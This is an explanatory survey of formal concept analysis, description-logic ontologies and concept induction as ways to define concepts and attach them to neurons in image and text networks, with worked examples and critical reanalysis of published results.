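A standard teaching example classifies 17 words for bodies of water by six attributes, such as running, natural and maritime. "Lake", "pond", "pool", "tarn" and "maar" (a lake in a volcanic crater) all get the same crosses, so no formal concept in that table contains a lake without also containing a pond. An English speaker distinguishes them by size, but the table has no column for size. Likewise, the attributes "zero" and "even" have the same crosses in the number table of Barbiero and colleagues, so any intent containing one would also contain the other.

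Errors in the table also affect the concepts, because the derivation operators treat every entry as fact. If the animal table omitted the penguin's feathers, the concept "bird" would disappear, because the sparrow would be the only feathered animal and the table would no longer distinguish the penguin from the platypus. A classifier trained on hundreds of examples might change little because of one wrong label.

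Many attributes are also matters of degree, and someone has to convert them into crosses. Suppose we add a "heavy" column to the table. A small bat weighs about 10 grams, a sparrow about 30 grams, and a penguin and a salmon several kilograms each. If "heavy" means above 20 grams, it applies to the same animals as "lays eggs", and the lattice keeps its six concepts. If it means above one kilogram, it applies only to the penguin and the salmon, and the table has nine formal concepts. A "does not fly" column would have the same effect, because its crosses would be in the same rows. The blanks in the "flies" column do not have this effect by themselves, because the theory derives concepts only from attributes that objects have.

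This conversion is called conceptual scaling. *Conceptual Analysis of Hypertext* (2018) describes the scales as encoding a user's faculty for interpretation, and the threshold for "heavy" fits that description. Someone has to choose the objects, attributes and thresholds, and the method then derives everything else from the table.

### How large can a lattice get?

Schmitt (2026) notes in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* that a context can have up to 2 to the power of min(|G|, |M|) formal concepts. Four animals and four attributes could have produced 16 concepts. They would have if each animal lacked exactly one attribute and no two lacked the same one, because every set of attributes would then be an intent. Twenty objects and twenty attributes arranged this way produce more than a million concepts.

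Real tables usually stay far below the limit. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) builds lattices for three image datasets, with each class as an object. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 each cover 100 categories of animals and things.

| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Share of cells with a cross | Upper limit | Actual formal concepts |
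|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 36.8% | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 64,315 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | 2.3% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 915 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 700 | 2.6% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1,593 |

The AwA2 table is the smallest but has by far the largest lattice, probably because it is much denser, and classes that share many attributes overlap in many different ways. The lattice took 37 seconds to compute, so size is less of an obstacle for a computer than for a reader, who can't inspect 64,315 concepts or even 915.

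One solution is to compute only some of the concepts. Schmitt uses those generated by a single object or a single attribute. There are at most |G| + |M| of these, and together they still cover every cross in the table. In the animal table, they include five of the six concepts, all except the one with no attributes.

### Neurons as attributes

So far the attributes have been words. If the objects are inputs and the attributes are neurons, the same definition yields concepts from a network's activity. An extent is then a set of inputs, and its intent is the set of neurons that respond to every input in that set.

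Neuroscientists did this first, when Endres and Földiák's *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008) applied the method to recordings from a high-level visual area of the cortex, using an exact Bayesian method to construct the formal context. Earlier decoding methods tried to infer which stimulus a subject had seen, whereas the lattice shows how the responses to many stimuli are related. They report signs of a "product-of-experts" code, in which each active neuron narrows down what the stimulus could be and the combination identifies it. Similarly, adding an attribute to a formal concept's intent can narrow its extent but never widen it. A follow-up by Endres, Földiák and Priss, *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding* (2009), also found indications that the responses represent faces hierarchically. It describes these features as robust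 to changes in attribute scaling, which makes them less likely to be a product of one particular threshold.

For artificial networks, Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, which they revised in 2026, use the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. They make two tables of numbers. One lists the activation of each neuron for each input, and the other lists the weight from each neuron to each class. An input g and a class c thus both become vectors of the same length, O(g) and W(c), and the network's score for the class is

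O(g) · W(c) + b

where b is a constant for that class, called its bias.

Before converting the numbers into crosses, they checked whether the numbers preserve the network's behaviour. For 24 networks and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they assigned each image to the class whose vector was closest to it. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, this class matched the network's prediction on 88% to 99.9% of images for 23 networks, and on 57.5% for MobileNetV1.

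The high agreement is less informative than it looks. The squared distance between the vectors is |O(g)|² − 2 O(g)·W(c) + |W(c)|², and the first term is the same for every class. The closest class is therefore the one with the largest O(g)·W(c) − |W(c)|²/2, which is the network's own rule with −|W(c)|²/2 in place of b. Hirth and Hanika attribute the exception to MobileNetV1's compact architecture, but its biases also vary the most of the 24 networks, so replacing them should lower agreement most there.

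The conversion into crosses is a harder test. Hirth and Hanika give each neuron n two attributes, "n is above the threshold" and "n is at or below the threshold". They convert each class's weights into a row of crosses in the same way, then match each image to the class with the most similar row. In the eight networks that use the Swish activation function, this reproduced 76% to 96% of the predictions. In the 16 that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, it reproduced at most 57%, and under 2% in 11 of them. Yet every class had a distinct row in all 24 networks, so a table can distinguish all the classes and still misrepresent how the network assigns images to them.

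Hirth and Hanika attribute this to ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and so offer no natural place for a threshold. They also trained one small network repeatedly on pictures of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, changing only the activation function and the layer sizes. The crosses reproduced 94% to 98% of the predictions with Tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, but they still reproduced 80% to 90% with ReLU, so ReLU can't be the whole explanation.

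They then trained five fruit networks with only 16 Tanh neurons in the last hidden layer. The crosses reproduced at least 96% of each network's predictions. But a cherry and a plum had identical rows in one network, as did a red apple and a Pink Lady in another, so no formal concept could separate the fruits in either pair. Even these small layers produced about 130,000 formal concepts per network, or 5,200 to 6,600 without the "at or below" attributes. With 32 neurons there were more than three million.

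An intent such as "neurons 3, 7 and 12 are above zero" is exact, but it means nothing to a person. To interpret the neurons, Hirth and Hanika add a second table listing the fruits' colours, shapes and biological families, and search for rules that connect the two tables. In one rule, neuron 13 is at or below its threshold for fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. In the other direction, low values on neurons 9, 13 and 14 indicate an orange fruit with a confidence of only about 0.54. The formal part of the method determines a concept's members and location, but whether people can understand the concept depends on vocabulary that a person supplies.

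This framework needs a feed-forward network with a distinct last hidden layer, and Hirth and Hanika say it would need a substantial extension to handle transformers. Other researchers connect lattices to a model's internals through directions in activation space (the lattice representation hypothesis) or through the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units.

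Schmitt applies the definition to the weights of a small network whose inputs are all the combinations of a few understandable properties, such as "a and b" or "a but not b". The method rounds the weights to binary numbers, records which digits are 1 in a three-dimensional table, and turns blocks of 1s into logical expressions. According to Schmitt, these expressions preserve the network's ability to classify. But the number of inputs doubles with every added property, so the method suits only problems with few properties.

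### Training a network to follow a lattice

Vemuri and colleagues use a lattice to decide which concepts a network should learn at which layers. An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts all its concepts at one layer, just before the output. But the early layers of an image network tend to respond to general features such as texture, and later layers to features of particular classes. Vemuri and colleagues therefore train earlier layers on more general levels of the lattice and later layers on more specific ones.

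Each level provides two training targets. The first is the union of the intents at that level, which is a list of attributes for the network to predict. The second is the set of classes that should remain possible for a given image, which is the union of all extents at that level that contain the image's true class. In the animal table, the general level that holds "egg-layer" and "warm-blooded animal" has the attributes "lays eggs" and "warm-blooded". For a photograph of a bat, the only extent at that level that contains the bat is {sparrow, penguin, bat}, so the network should rule out the salmon. One level down, the list contains all four attributes, and the set of possible classes shrinks to the sparrow and the bat.

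To match levels with layers, they cluster a layer's activations for the training images into as many groups as there are classes, then count how many different classes an average group contains. This number is high in early layers because the network has not yet separated the classes. They pair a layer with a level whose extents contain a similar number of classes.

At each chosen depth j, one small component predicts the attributes, and another computes a score s_j(c) for every class c from those predictions. The model then adjusts the scores using those from the previous chosen depth:

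ŝ_j(c) = s_j(c) · σ(s_{j−1}(c))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a class scored low at the earlier depth, σ is close to 0 and the class is unlikely to be predicted later. Training penalises wrong attributes and groups at each depth, and a wrong class at the end.

Vemuri and colleagues compared their models with ten existing concept-based models and a naive variant of their own. The naive variant stacks the attribute lists from several levels after the last layer instead of distributing them through the network. The table shows the accuracy and, in brackets, the average impurity of the clusters across the network's depth. Lower impurity means fewer classes are mixed.

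| Model | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 88.3% (0.66) | 90.4% (0.63) | 76.6% (0.71) |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 86.0% (0.66) | 90.4% (0.62) | 79.1% (0.71) |
| Concept embedding model | 86.5% (0.68) | 93.1% (0.65) | 77.3% (0.81) |
| Naive lattice variant | 88.4% (0.67) | 88.3% (0.66) | 82.4% (0.69) |
| Full lattice model | 91.9% (0.57) | 92.1% (0.57) | 79.5% (0.62) |

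The full model was the most accurate only on ImageNet100. On AwA2, concept embedding models beat it, and another baseline did so by a tenth of a point. On CIFAR100 it lost to the naive variant by three points, so distributing the levels through the network seems to have reduced accuracy there. It had the lowest impurity on all three datasets, partly because its intermediate layers are explicitly trained to separate groups of classes, unlike those of the ordinary bottleneck model.

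These models also use little of the lattice. The AwA2 lattice has 26 levels, but every model in the main comparison uses only two, one of single classes and one more general, each to train a different depth of the network. On CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 73.9% when Vemuri and colleagues replaced the general level with one three steps higher. Much of the gain on ImageNet100 seems to come from adjusting the scores, since accuracy without the adjustment was 88.2%, about the same as for the ordinary bottleneck.

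To test whether it matters that the hierarchy comes from formal concept analysis, Vemuri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to sort the attributes into a general and a specific set, with matching groups of classes, and trained on that hierarchy instead. Accuracy hardly changed (91.5%, 92.7% and 80.4% on the three datasets). But when they switched off a random 1% of the attributes, the lattice model's accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9% to 60.6%, while the GPT-4 version's fell only from 91.5% to 89.2%. CIFAR100 showed a similar contrast, and on AwA2 neither model changed much.

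Vemuri and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that less information leaks through the lattice model's attributes. That is plausible, but 1% of 700 attributes is seven, and a model that loses 31 points when seven values are wrong is also fragile. The attribute accuracy they report adds to this concern. The most accurate ImageNet100 model had an attribute accuracy of 88.5%. Giving attributes more weight in training raised this to 95.2% but made the class predictions worse. Only 2.6% of the cells in that table have a cross, so a model that predicted every attribute absent would be about 97% accurate.

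A practical benefit is that users can correct the model at the right level of generality. A model that confuses a dog with an elephant has general attributes wrong, while one that confuses a dog with a cat has specific attributes wrong. Vemuri and colleagues found the depth at which the true class dropped out of the predicted group and changed attributes there. On ImageNet100, this corrected more errors than changing attributes at the last layer.

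The quality of the table limits the quality of the concepts derived from it. Experts supplied the attributes for AwA2, but for the other two datasets the researchers asked GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class. The attributes of the Komodo dragon include "a keeper", "a heat lamp" and "a water dish", which describe a zoo rather than the animal. The electric ray has both "fish" and "mammal", so formal concept analysis will correctly derive from the table a concept of mammals whose extent includes a fish. A formal context records only which attributes each object has, so excluding this entry would require a separate rule that no fish is a mammal.

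## How does an ontology define a concept?

In computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary together with axioms that restrict how its terms relate to each other. An axiom is a statement taken to be true of everything in a domain, such as "No fish is a mammal". Gruber (1993) gives the best-known definition in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, calling an ontology "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". He uses "conceptualization" to mean the objects, categories and relationships that people assume to exist in some area of interest.

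Gruber's software pairs each term with a written description for people and axioms for programs. In one of his engineering examples, the description defines a "connection" as a conduit that carries energy, matter or information between modules. The axiom requires only that a connection be a module without internal variables. The software does not interpret the description, so a program cannot infer anything about conduits.

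A taxonomy arranges a list of terms into a hierarchy, from general to specific. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, counts such a hierarchy as the simplest kind of ontology. The hierarchy can place "fish" and "mammal" under "animal", but it needs a further axiom to state that no animal is both.

Implications in formal concept analysis look similar to an ontology's axioms, but a program derives them from a table. An ontology's author asserts its axioms, which also apply to things that no table lists. For example, the axiom "whatever flies is warm-blooded" would apply to houseflies even if no table listed them.

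### How to read a definition

Description logics are a family of languages for writing such axioms, and they are the basis of OWL, the web ontology language. *Description Logics*, by Knorr and Hitzler, traces these languages to taxonomic networks of terms, which researchers then gave a precise logical meaning.

*A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of names. A class name such as Equine stands for a set of things, a role name such as hasCoatPattern stands for a relation between two things, and an individual name stands for a single thing. A class with a simple name is atomic. A few logical symbols combine atomic classes and roles into longer class expressions.

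These names get their formal meaning from an interpretation, which consists of a set of things, called the domain, and an assignment. The assignment gives each atomic class a subset of the domain, each role a set of pairs, and each individual name one thing. The domain and assignment together determine the members of every longer expression.

Suppose the domain contains a zebra, a horse, a tiger, a striped pattern and a plain pattern. Equine contains the zebra and the horse, Feline contains the tiger, and Stripes contains the striped pattern. The role hasCoatPattern pairs the zebra and the tiger with the striped pattern, and the horse with the plain one.

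| Expression | Members in general | Members in this domain |
|---|---|---|
| Equine ⊔ Feline (disjunction) | Everything in at least one of the classes | Zebra, horse, tiger |
| ¬Equine (negation) | Everything outside the class | Tiger, both patterns |
| ∃hasCoatPattern.Stripes (existential restriction) | Everything with at least one coat pattern in Stripes | Zebra, tiger |
| ∀hasCoatPattern.Stripes (universal restriction) | Everything with no coat pattern outside Stripes | Zebra, tiger, both patterns |
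| Equine ⊓ ∃hasCoatPattern.Stripes (conjunction) | Everything that meets both conditions | Zebra |

The two patterns satisfy the universal restriction because they have no coat pattern, and therefore none outside Stripes. Krötzsch and colleagues say that forgetting such cases is a common error. An author who wants only things with striped coats has to add the existential restriction.

### Deriving a statement that nobody wrote

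Axioms connect these expressions. C ⊑ D means that every member of C is a member of D, C ≡ D means that they have the same members, and ⊥ stands for the class with no members. Here is a small ontology:

1. Zebra ≡ Equine ⊓ ∃hasCoatPattern.Stripes
2. Equine ⊑ Mammal
3. Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥
4. StripedMammal ≡ Mammal ⊓ ∃hasCoatPattern.Stripes

All four are general axioms about classes. An ontology can also contain facts about individuals, for example that an animal called Marty belongs to Equine.

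A model of an ontology is an interpretation that makes every axiom and fact in the ontology true. A statement follows from the ontology if it is true in every model. One class subsumes another if, in every model, it contains all of the other's members.

StripedMammal subsumes Zebra, although no axiom mentions both. In any model, any member x of Zebra is an equine and has a coat pattern in Stripes, by axiom 1. By axiom 2, x is a mammal, so it meets both conditions in axiom 4 and is a striped mammal. By axiom 3, x is also not a fish. Software can't check infinitely many models, so it applies deduction rules that logicians have proved correct.

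Axiom 3 would have exposed GPT-3's error in describing the electric ray as both a fish and a mammal. If we add that electric rays are both fish and mammals, the class ElectricRay has no members in any model. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) calls an ontology with such a class incoherent. If someone then records a particular ray as an individual, the ontology has no model and is inconsistent. Every statement follows from an inconsistent ontology, since there is no model in which the statement is false. One wrong fact can therefore make all the conclusions worthless, so software has to test for consistency first. If the test fails, a person still has to decide whether the mistake is "fish", "mammal" or the axiom.

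Axiom 1 is a classical definition, because its conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Somali wild asses are equines with striped legs, so the axiom classifies them as zebras if someone records the leg stripes as a coat pattern. We could avoid this by replacing ≡ with ⊑, which makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient. But then a program could no longer conclude that an animal is a zebra from its family and coat. Gruber's language also lets authors choose between these two forms.

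### What is not stated is unknown

In a formal context, if someone forgets to enter a cross, the object is treated as lacking that attribute. Description logics instead make the open-world assumption. *A Survey on how Description Logic Ontologies Benefit from Formal Concept Analysis* (2011) explains that, under this assumption, missing information about an individual indicates only a lack of knowledge. If an ontology states that a penguin is a bird and that all birds have feathers, a program will infer that the penguin has feathers even if nobody has recorded them.

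Krötzsch and colleagues give an example of an ontology in which John is Julia's only named child, but Julia has at least three children. These facts are consistent because the other children may exist without having names in the ontology, although many people expect a contradiction.

A missing label does not show that a concept is absent from an image. This matters for explanation methods because they often take their negative examples from image labels. A photograph labelled "horse" and "fence" may also contain stripes.

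*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) uses concept induction, which searches for a class expression that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A positive example is covered if the ontology and the labels imply that it belongs to the class. A negative example is excluded if they do not imply this. Suppose all ten negative photographs show a door, but annotators labelled it in only four. The class "contains a door" would then count as correctly excluding the other six.

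A stricter method would require proof that each negative example lies outside the class. Dalal and colleagues could not have provided this proof, because their ontology contains only a hierarchy. A hierarchy and a set of positive labels are always consistent with every class containing everything, so no one can prove from them that an example lies outside a class. That would require axioms like "no fish is a mammal" or annotators who also record what is absent.

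The weaker requirement causes more error when the labels are less complete. The photographs here come from ADE20K, whose object labels are extensive, so the error may be small for "door". It could be much larger for a property such as "striped" if nobody asked the annotators to look for it.

### What common sources define and what they only name

Researchers who explain models usually take concepts from existing sources and rarely write their own axioms. These sources differ in how much they define.

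| Source | Content | What it states formally |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Over 100,000 sets of synonyms, which linguists and lexicographers maintain | Mainly which terms are kinds of others |
| Wikidata | Over 100 million items, about 23,000 of them classes, which volunteers edit | Subclass and instance links, and over 11,000 properties such as "part of" |
| Wikipedia concept hierarchy | About 2 million classes | Subclass links only, in the version that Dalal and colleagues use |
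| Expert ontologies in medicine and biology | Often large vocabularies of technical terms | Hierarchies and, in some cases, definitions that combine classes and roles |

WordNet places "zebra" under "equine", so a program can derive that zebras are mammals. The stripes appear only in a written gloss, so a program can't use the hierarchy to derive that zebras are striped or to recognise a striped equine as a zebra. The same is true of any hierarchy that contains only subclass links. Someone asking whether "striped" influenced a prediction would get a name and some neighbouring terms from such a hierarchy, but no definition.

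Expert ontologies can contain more. Krötzsch and colleagues report that modellers have used a description logic called EL for large ontologies, particularly in the life sciences. EL has conjunction and existential restriction but omits disjunction, negation and universal restriction to keep reasoning fast. It can express the zebra definition, and can define viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus. Extended versions can also state that two classes share no members. But each definition relies on other terms, such as "virus" and "cause", which the author must either define too or leave undefined.

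### Using a knowledge graph to collect examples

A source without definitions can still help users who define concepts by examples. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this. A user who types "house" first chooses between a building, a television drama, a style of dance music and the United States House of Representatives. The tool then shows example images. If these do not match the intended concept, the user can move up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage" or "tree house", and choose which narrower concepts to include.

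For images, the tool searches Wikimedia Commons, a media archive linked to Wikidata, for pictures connected to the chosen item or to any of its subclasses and instances. A photograph of a cottage can therefore be used as an example of a house without anyone labelling it "house". For text, the tool takes sentences from the Wikipedia article on the concept and, if there are too few, from articles on its subclasses. For negative examples, it randomly samples unrelated images, or sentences from other articles.

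Tětková and colleagues used the examples to train concept activation vectors and regions on two image models and two text models released between 2018 and 2022. For five concepts, including "bicycle" and "cat", they compared the Wikimedia images with hand-labelled Pascal images. Wikimedia had far more images, with 31,158 of cats compared with 1,080 in Pascal. The classifiers trained on Wikimedia were more accurate for four of the five concepts, though each classifier was tested on images from its own source. With only 30 or 50 examples, accuracy was fairly low and varied between layers for some concepts. It became stable above 200 examples and was highest with 1,000.

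In later layers, classifiers trained on Wikimedia images also recognised the concepts in Pascal images. Their accuracy was 65% to 85% for models with only general training and 73% to 97% for models with further training on a specific task, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the two sources gave different vectors for the same concept, with cosine similarities between 0.15 and 0.5. Resampling the negative examples made less difference, with average similarities between 0.59 and 0.86. Part of that variation is the kind of sampling noise that Wenkmann and Garreau later measured.

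The similarity between sources is higher than Ramaswamy and colleagues found for their two datasets, although the models and concepts differed. It is still low for two sets of examples that are supposed to define the same concept. Choosing the right Wikidata item specifies which sense of "cat" the user means, but the vector still depends on which images the archive contains.

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether the models' vectors follow the hierarchy. They took "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle" and trained a vector for each narrower concept up to two levels below them in WordNet. They drew three narrower concepts at a time, two from the same group and one from another, and looked for the two with the most similar vectors. Random choice would select any given pair a third of the time. Pairs of fruits or motor vehicles were the most similar in 87% to 97% of trials, pairs of sports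 in 55% to 65%, and unrelated pairs in about 10%. They suggest that sports did worse because "sport" is a broader concept with more branches.

They interpret this as alignment between the models and human knowledge. The image models had trained on ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet, but that can't fully explain the result because the text models gave similar results. A more serious problem is that the test measures similarity, and apples and berries could have similar vectors because they appear in similar pictures and sentences. The test therefore provides no evidence that a model has anything like the rule that every apple is a fruit. In another test, the region for a main concept in later layers often contained the examples of its narrower concepts. This evidence is also weaker than it seems, because the tool had collected some of its examples for "sport" from the subclasses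 of "sport".

### The grounding problem

The four zebra axioms also have models without any animals. In one such model, the domain is the positive whole numbers, Mammal contains the even numbers, Fish contains the odd numbers, and Equine contains the multiples of 4. The relation hasCoatPattern pairs each number with its divisors, and Stripes contains only the number 3. Zebra then contains the multiples of 12, and StripedMammal contains the multiples of 6. All four axioms are true in this model. The derived statement is also true, because every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6.

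More axioms could exclude this interpretation but not every interpretation like it. If we take a model with real zebras and replace each thing in it with its own number, keeping the same pattern of sets and pairs, every axiom will still be true. Krötzsch and colleagues note that a name in an ontology has "no intrinsic meaning" and that its intended meaning does not affect the formal semantics.

Guarino reached a similar conclusion by asking what it would take to specify an intension. An interpretation gives each class only an extension, so he represents the intension as a function that returns the extension in each possible state of affairs. For the relation "above" between toy blocks, the function takes an arrangement of the blocks and returns every pair in which the first is above the second. Functions of this kind still cannot distinguish "triangle" from "trilateral", since every possible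 figure with three angles also has three sides. Axioms can only approximate the set of models that fit these functions, and Guarino writes that even the exact set "just excludes some absurd interpretations".

No axiom determines which pixels or activations count as Stripes, which is a practical difficulty for a method that explains an image model. Stevan Harnad described the general problem in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recounts his illustration, in which a person who reads no Chinese looks up characters in a dictionary that explains Chinese in Chinese. An outside observer might find every answer correct, but the person would not understand any of them, and a longer dictionary would only add more characters to look up.

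According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's own solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to the ability to perceive and identify things, and to build all other symbols by combining these. A system that could recognise equines and stripes would then need only axiom 1 to have a grounded symbol for zebras. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that this solution fails. Even without a theory of meaning, explanation methods can work if they have a procedure that decides whether each image shows stripes and agrees with people's judgements often enough to be useful.

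Human annotators can link photographs to the classes in an ontology. Dalal and colleagues use the object labels on each photograph, so one labelled "door" becomes an example of the class with exactly that name. It also becomes an example of every more general class above "door" in the hierarchy, without further labelling. Matching by spelling is easy to automate, but it doesn't distinguish "crane" the bird from "crane" the machine. Tětková and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

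A classifier can replace the annotators, but its errors then carry over into the definition, and every extra condition adds another chance of error. For example, if one classifier is right about Equine for 95% of photographs and another is right about Stripes for 90%, and their errors are independent, both will be right for about 86%.

One could also compute the link directly from the pixels. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes each image patch by 338 numbers that measure properties such as contrast, coarseness and edge direction. It divides the values into ranges and records in an OWL ontology which range each patch falls into. The formulas are explicit, so anyone can recompute whether a patch belongs to a class. However, "strong edges in one direction" is not the same concept as "striped",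 since a single fence post might have such edges too. Someone must also choose the boundaries of the ranges, as with the threshold for "heavy" in a formal context.

All these procedures link classes to images. A claim that a network uses "striped" also needs a link between the class and the network's activations.

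## How can an ontology's concepts be attached to a network's neurons?

One way to link an ontology to a network is to start with a single neuron, collect images that activate it, and search the ontology for a class that fits them. This is a use of concept induction, which is older than its application to neural networks. Its inputs are a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a knowledge base K, which combines the ontology's axioms with the labels on each example. The aim is to find a class expression E such that

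K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail". For a neuron, P contains images that activate it strongly, and N contains images that activate it weakly or not at all. A concept in this method is a class expression, and the search returns one as a hypothesis about what the neuron detects.

### A search over six photographs

Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10. Photographs that produce an activation of at least 8 (80% of the highest) go into P, those that produce at most 2 (20%) go into N, and the method ignores the rest.

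| Photograph | Activation | Labelled objects | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Zebra, grass | P |
| 2 | 8.9 | Tiger, tree | P |
| 3 | 8.1 | Zebra, tree | P |
| 4 | 1.7 | Horse, grass | N |
| 5 | 0.8 | Lion, tree | N |
| 6 | 0 | Car, road | N |

K contains these labels and a few axioms. Zebras are equines with a striped coat, and tigers are felines with a striped coat. Horses are equines, lions are felines, and all equines and felines are mammals.

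A refinement search starts from the most general class, Thing, which contains everything, and makes it more specific in small steps. A step can replace a class with one of its subclasses, add a second condition, or add a restriction such as "contains a mammal". The program scores each new candidate and continues from the promising ones. One common score is coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives that E covers + negatives that E excludes) / (all examples)

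| Candidate | Positives covered | Negatives excluded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| ∃contains.Mammal | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| ∃contains.Zebra | 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| ∃contains.∃hasCoatPattern.Stripes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The last expression describes photographs that contain something with a striped coat. No annotator labelled anything "striped", but the axioms about zebras and tigers imply that these animals have striped coats. If K contained only a hierarchy of classes, the search would have to use a list such as "contains a zebra or a tiger".

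That list and "contains a striped mammal" also have a coverage of 1.00. A photograph of a striped cat would distinguish the list from the other two expressions, but none of the six photographs shows one. The program has to choose by some other rule, such as preferring the shorter expression.

DL-Learner, an established program for refinement search, is slow because it has to make new deductions about the examples for each candidate. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* that one run can take over two hours, and that labelling neurons could require thousands of runs. They instead used ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), which considers a narrower range of expressions and is 10 to 100 times faster.

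Users can misread a formal expression, as happened with ECII's output in this pilot study. One result was ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed), which Dalal and colleagues read as a table and a bed in the same image. In description logic, it describes an image containing a single object that is both a table and a bed. The intended meaning requires two restrictions, ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed.

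### Labelling the neurons of a scene classifier

The same group at Kansas State University then ran a fuller study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. They examined the 64 neurons in the layer before the output, because later layers tend to respond to whole objects and their ontology consisted of object classes. The ontology was the Wikipedia hierarchy of about two million classes, which they linked to 1,370 photographs through the object labels. Fifty of the neurons activated for at least one photograph, and the group labelled each of these with ECII's top-ranked expression.

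All 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96, but this is weak evidence because the positive sets were much smaller than the negative ones. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, an expression that is true of no image has a coverage of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. One neuron received the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999. The researchers later collected 87 new photographs of paper towels and jars, and none activated the neuron.

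They tested each label on new photographs, downloading up to about 200 results from Google Images and using 80% of them for a first test. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its photographs in this test activated the neuron. Twenty of the 50 labels passed. For example, 165 of the 186 photographs for "crosswalk" (89%) activated neuron 1, compared with 29% of the photographs for other labels. The criterion did not include this second percentage, so "building" also passed, although its neuron activated for 72% of the photographs for other labels.

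The test was probably weaker than the paper describes. It defines "activated" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72 for neuron 1. The paper reports that 43 of 47 crosswalk photographs in a second batch activated this neuron, but the batch's median activation was only 4.13, which is impossible with a threshold of 8.72. The published numbers fit a threshold of zero instead. For every neuron, the median activation for other photographs is above 0 if more than half of them activated it, and 0 if fewer than half did. If the threshold was zero, a confirmed label means only that most of its photographs activate the neuron to some degree. Neuron 1's crosswalk label came from images with activations above 8.72, but typical crosswalk photographs produce less than half of that.

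Searching the web by keyword also introduces errors. In the pilot study, "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. In the fuller study, ECII's first choice for neuron 62 was "sideboard", but only 21% of sideboard photographs activated the neuron. Its third choice, "buffet", passed, with 84% of photographs activating the neuron. "Buffet" can mean a sideboard or a meal, so the difference may come from photographs of food.

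### Comparing the activations of two groups

Dalal and colleagues used the remaining photographs for a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another without assuming that they follow a normal curve. Suppose three crosswalk photographs give activations of 6, 5 and 2, and four other photographs give 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each crosswalk photograph is paired with each of the other four, which makes 12 pairs. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the crosswalk photograph has the higher activation, which is 10 in this example.

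If the label were unrelated to the activations, we would expect U to be about 6. Of the 35 ways to divide these seven values into groups of three and four, four give a U of 10 or more, so the p-value is 4/35, or 0.11. This is above the usual limit of 0.05. The result depends partly on the number of photographs, so a small difference can pass the test with many photographs even though one that looks large can fail with few.

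All of the 20 confirmed labels except "building" passed. Each test compared 21 to 53 photographs for the label with more than 600 others, so a label could pass even if the difference in activation was small. For most labels, though, it was large. For example, the median activation of neuron 1 was 4.13 for photographs of crosswalks and 0 for the others.

### Comparison with labels from other models

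In 2024, Dalal and colleagues compared these labels with labels from two other methods for the same network. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses a model trained on images and text to match each neuron to one of 20,000 common English words, and needs no object labels. For the second, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object labels of the positive and negative images and asked what distinguished the two groups.

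| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, passed the Mann-Whitney test | Different labels that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

The last column is a recount from the detailed results of Dalal and colleagues, who report 19, 5 and 12 different labels and conclude that concept induction performed best. The recount narrows concept induction's lead over GPT-4, which labelled more neurons. GPT-4's count should probably be 26 rather than 25, because one label was rejected with a stated p-value of 0.164, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016.

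The better argument for concept induction is that its labels are more specific than GPT-4's. Five of GPT-4's labels, including "bedroom" and "kitchen", are scenes that the network was trained to recognise. Such labels are unsurprising in the layer before the output, and a user learns little from them about how the network recognises a bedroom. Concept induction gave labels such as "night table" and "shower stall, cistern". A person can also check why an expression covers an image, which is not possible for GPT-4's answers.

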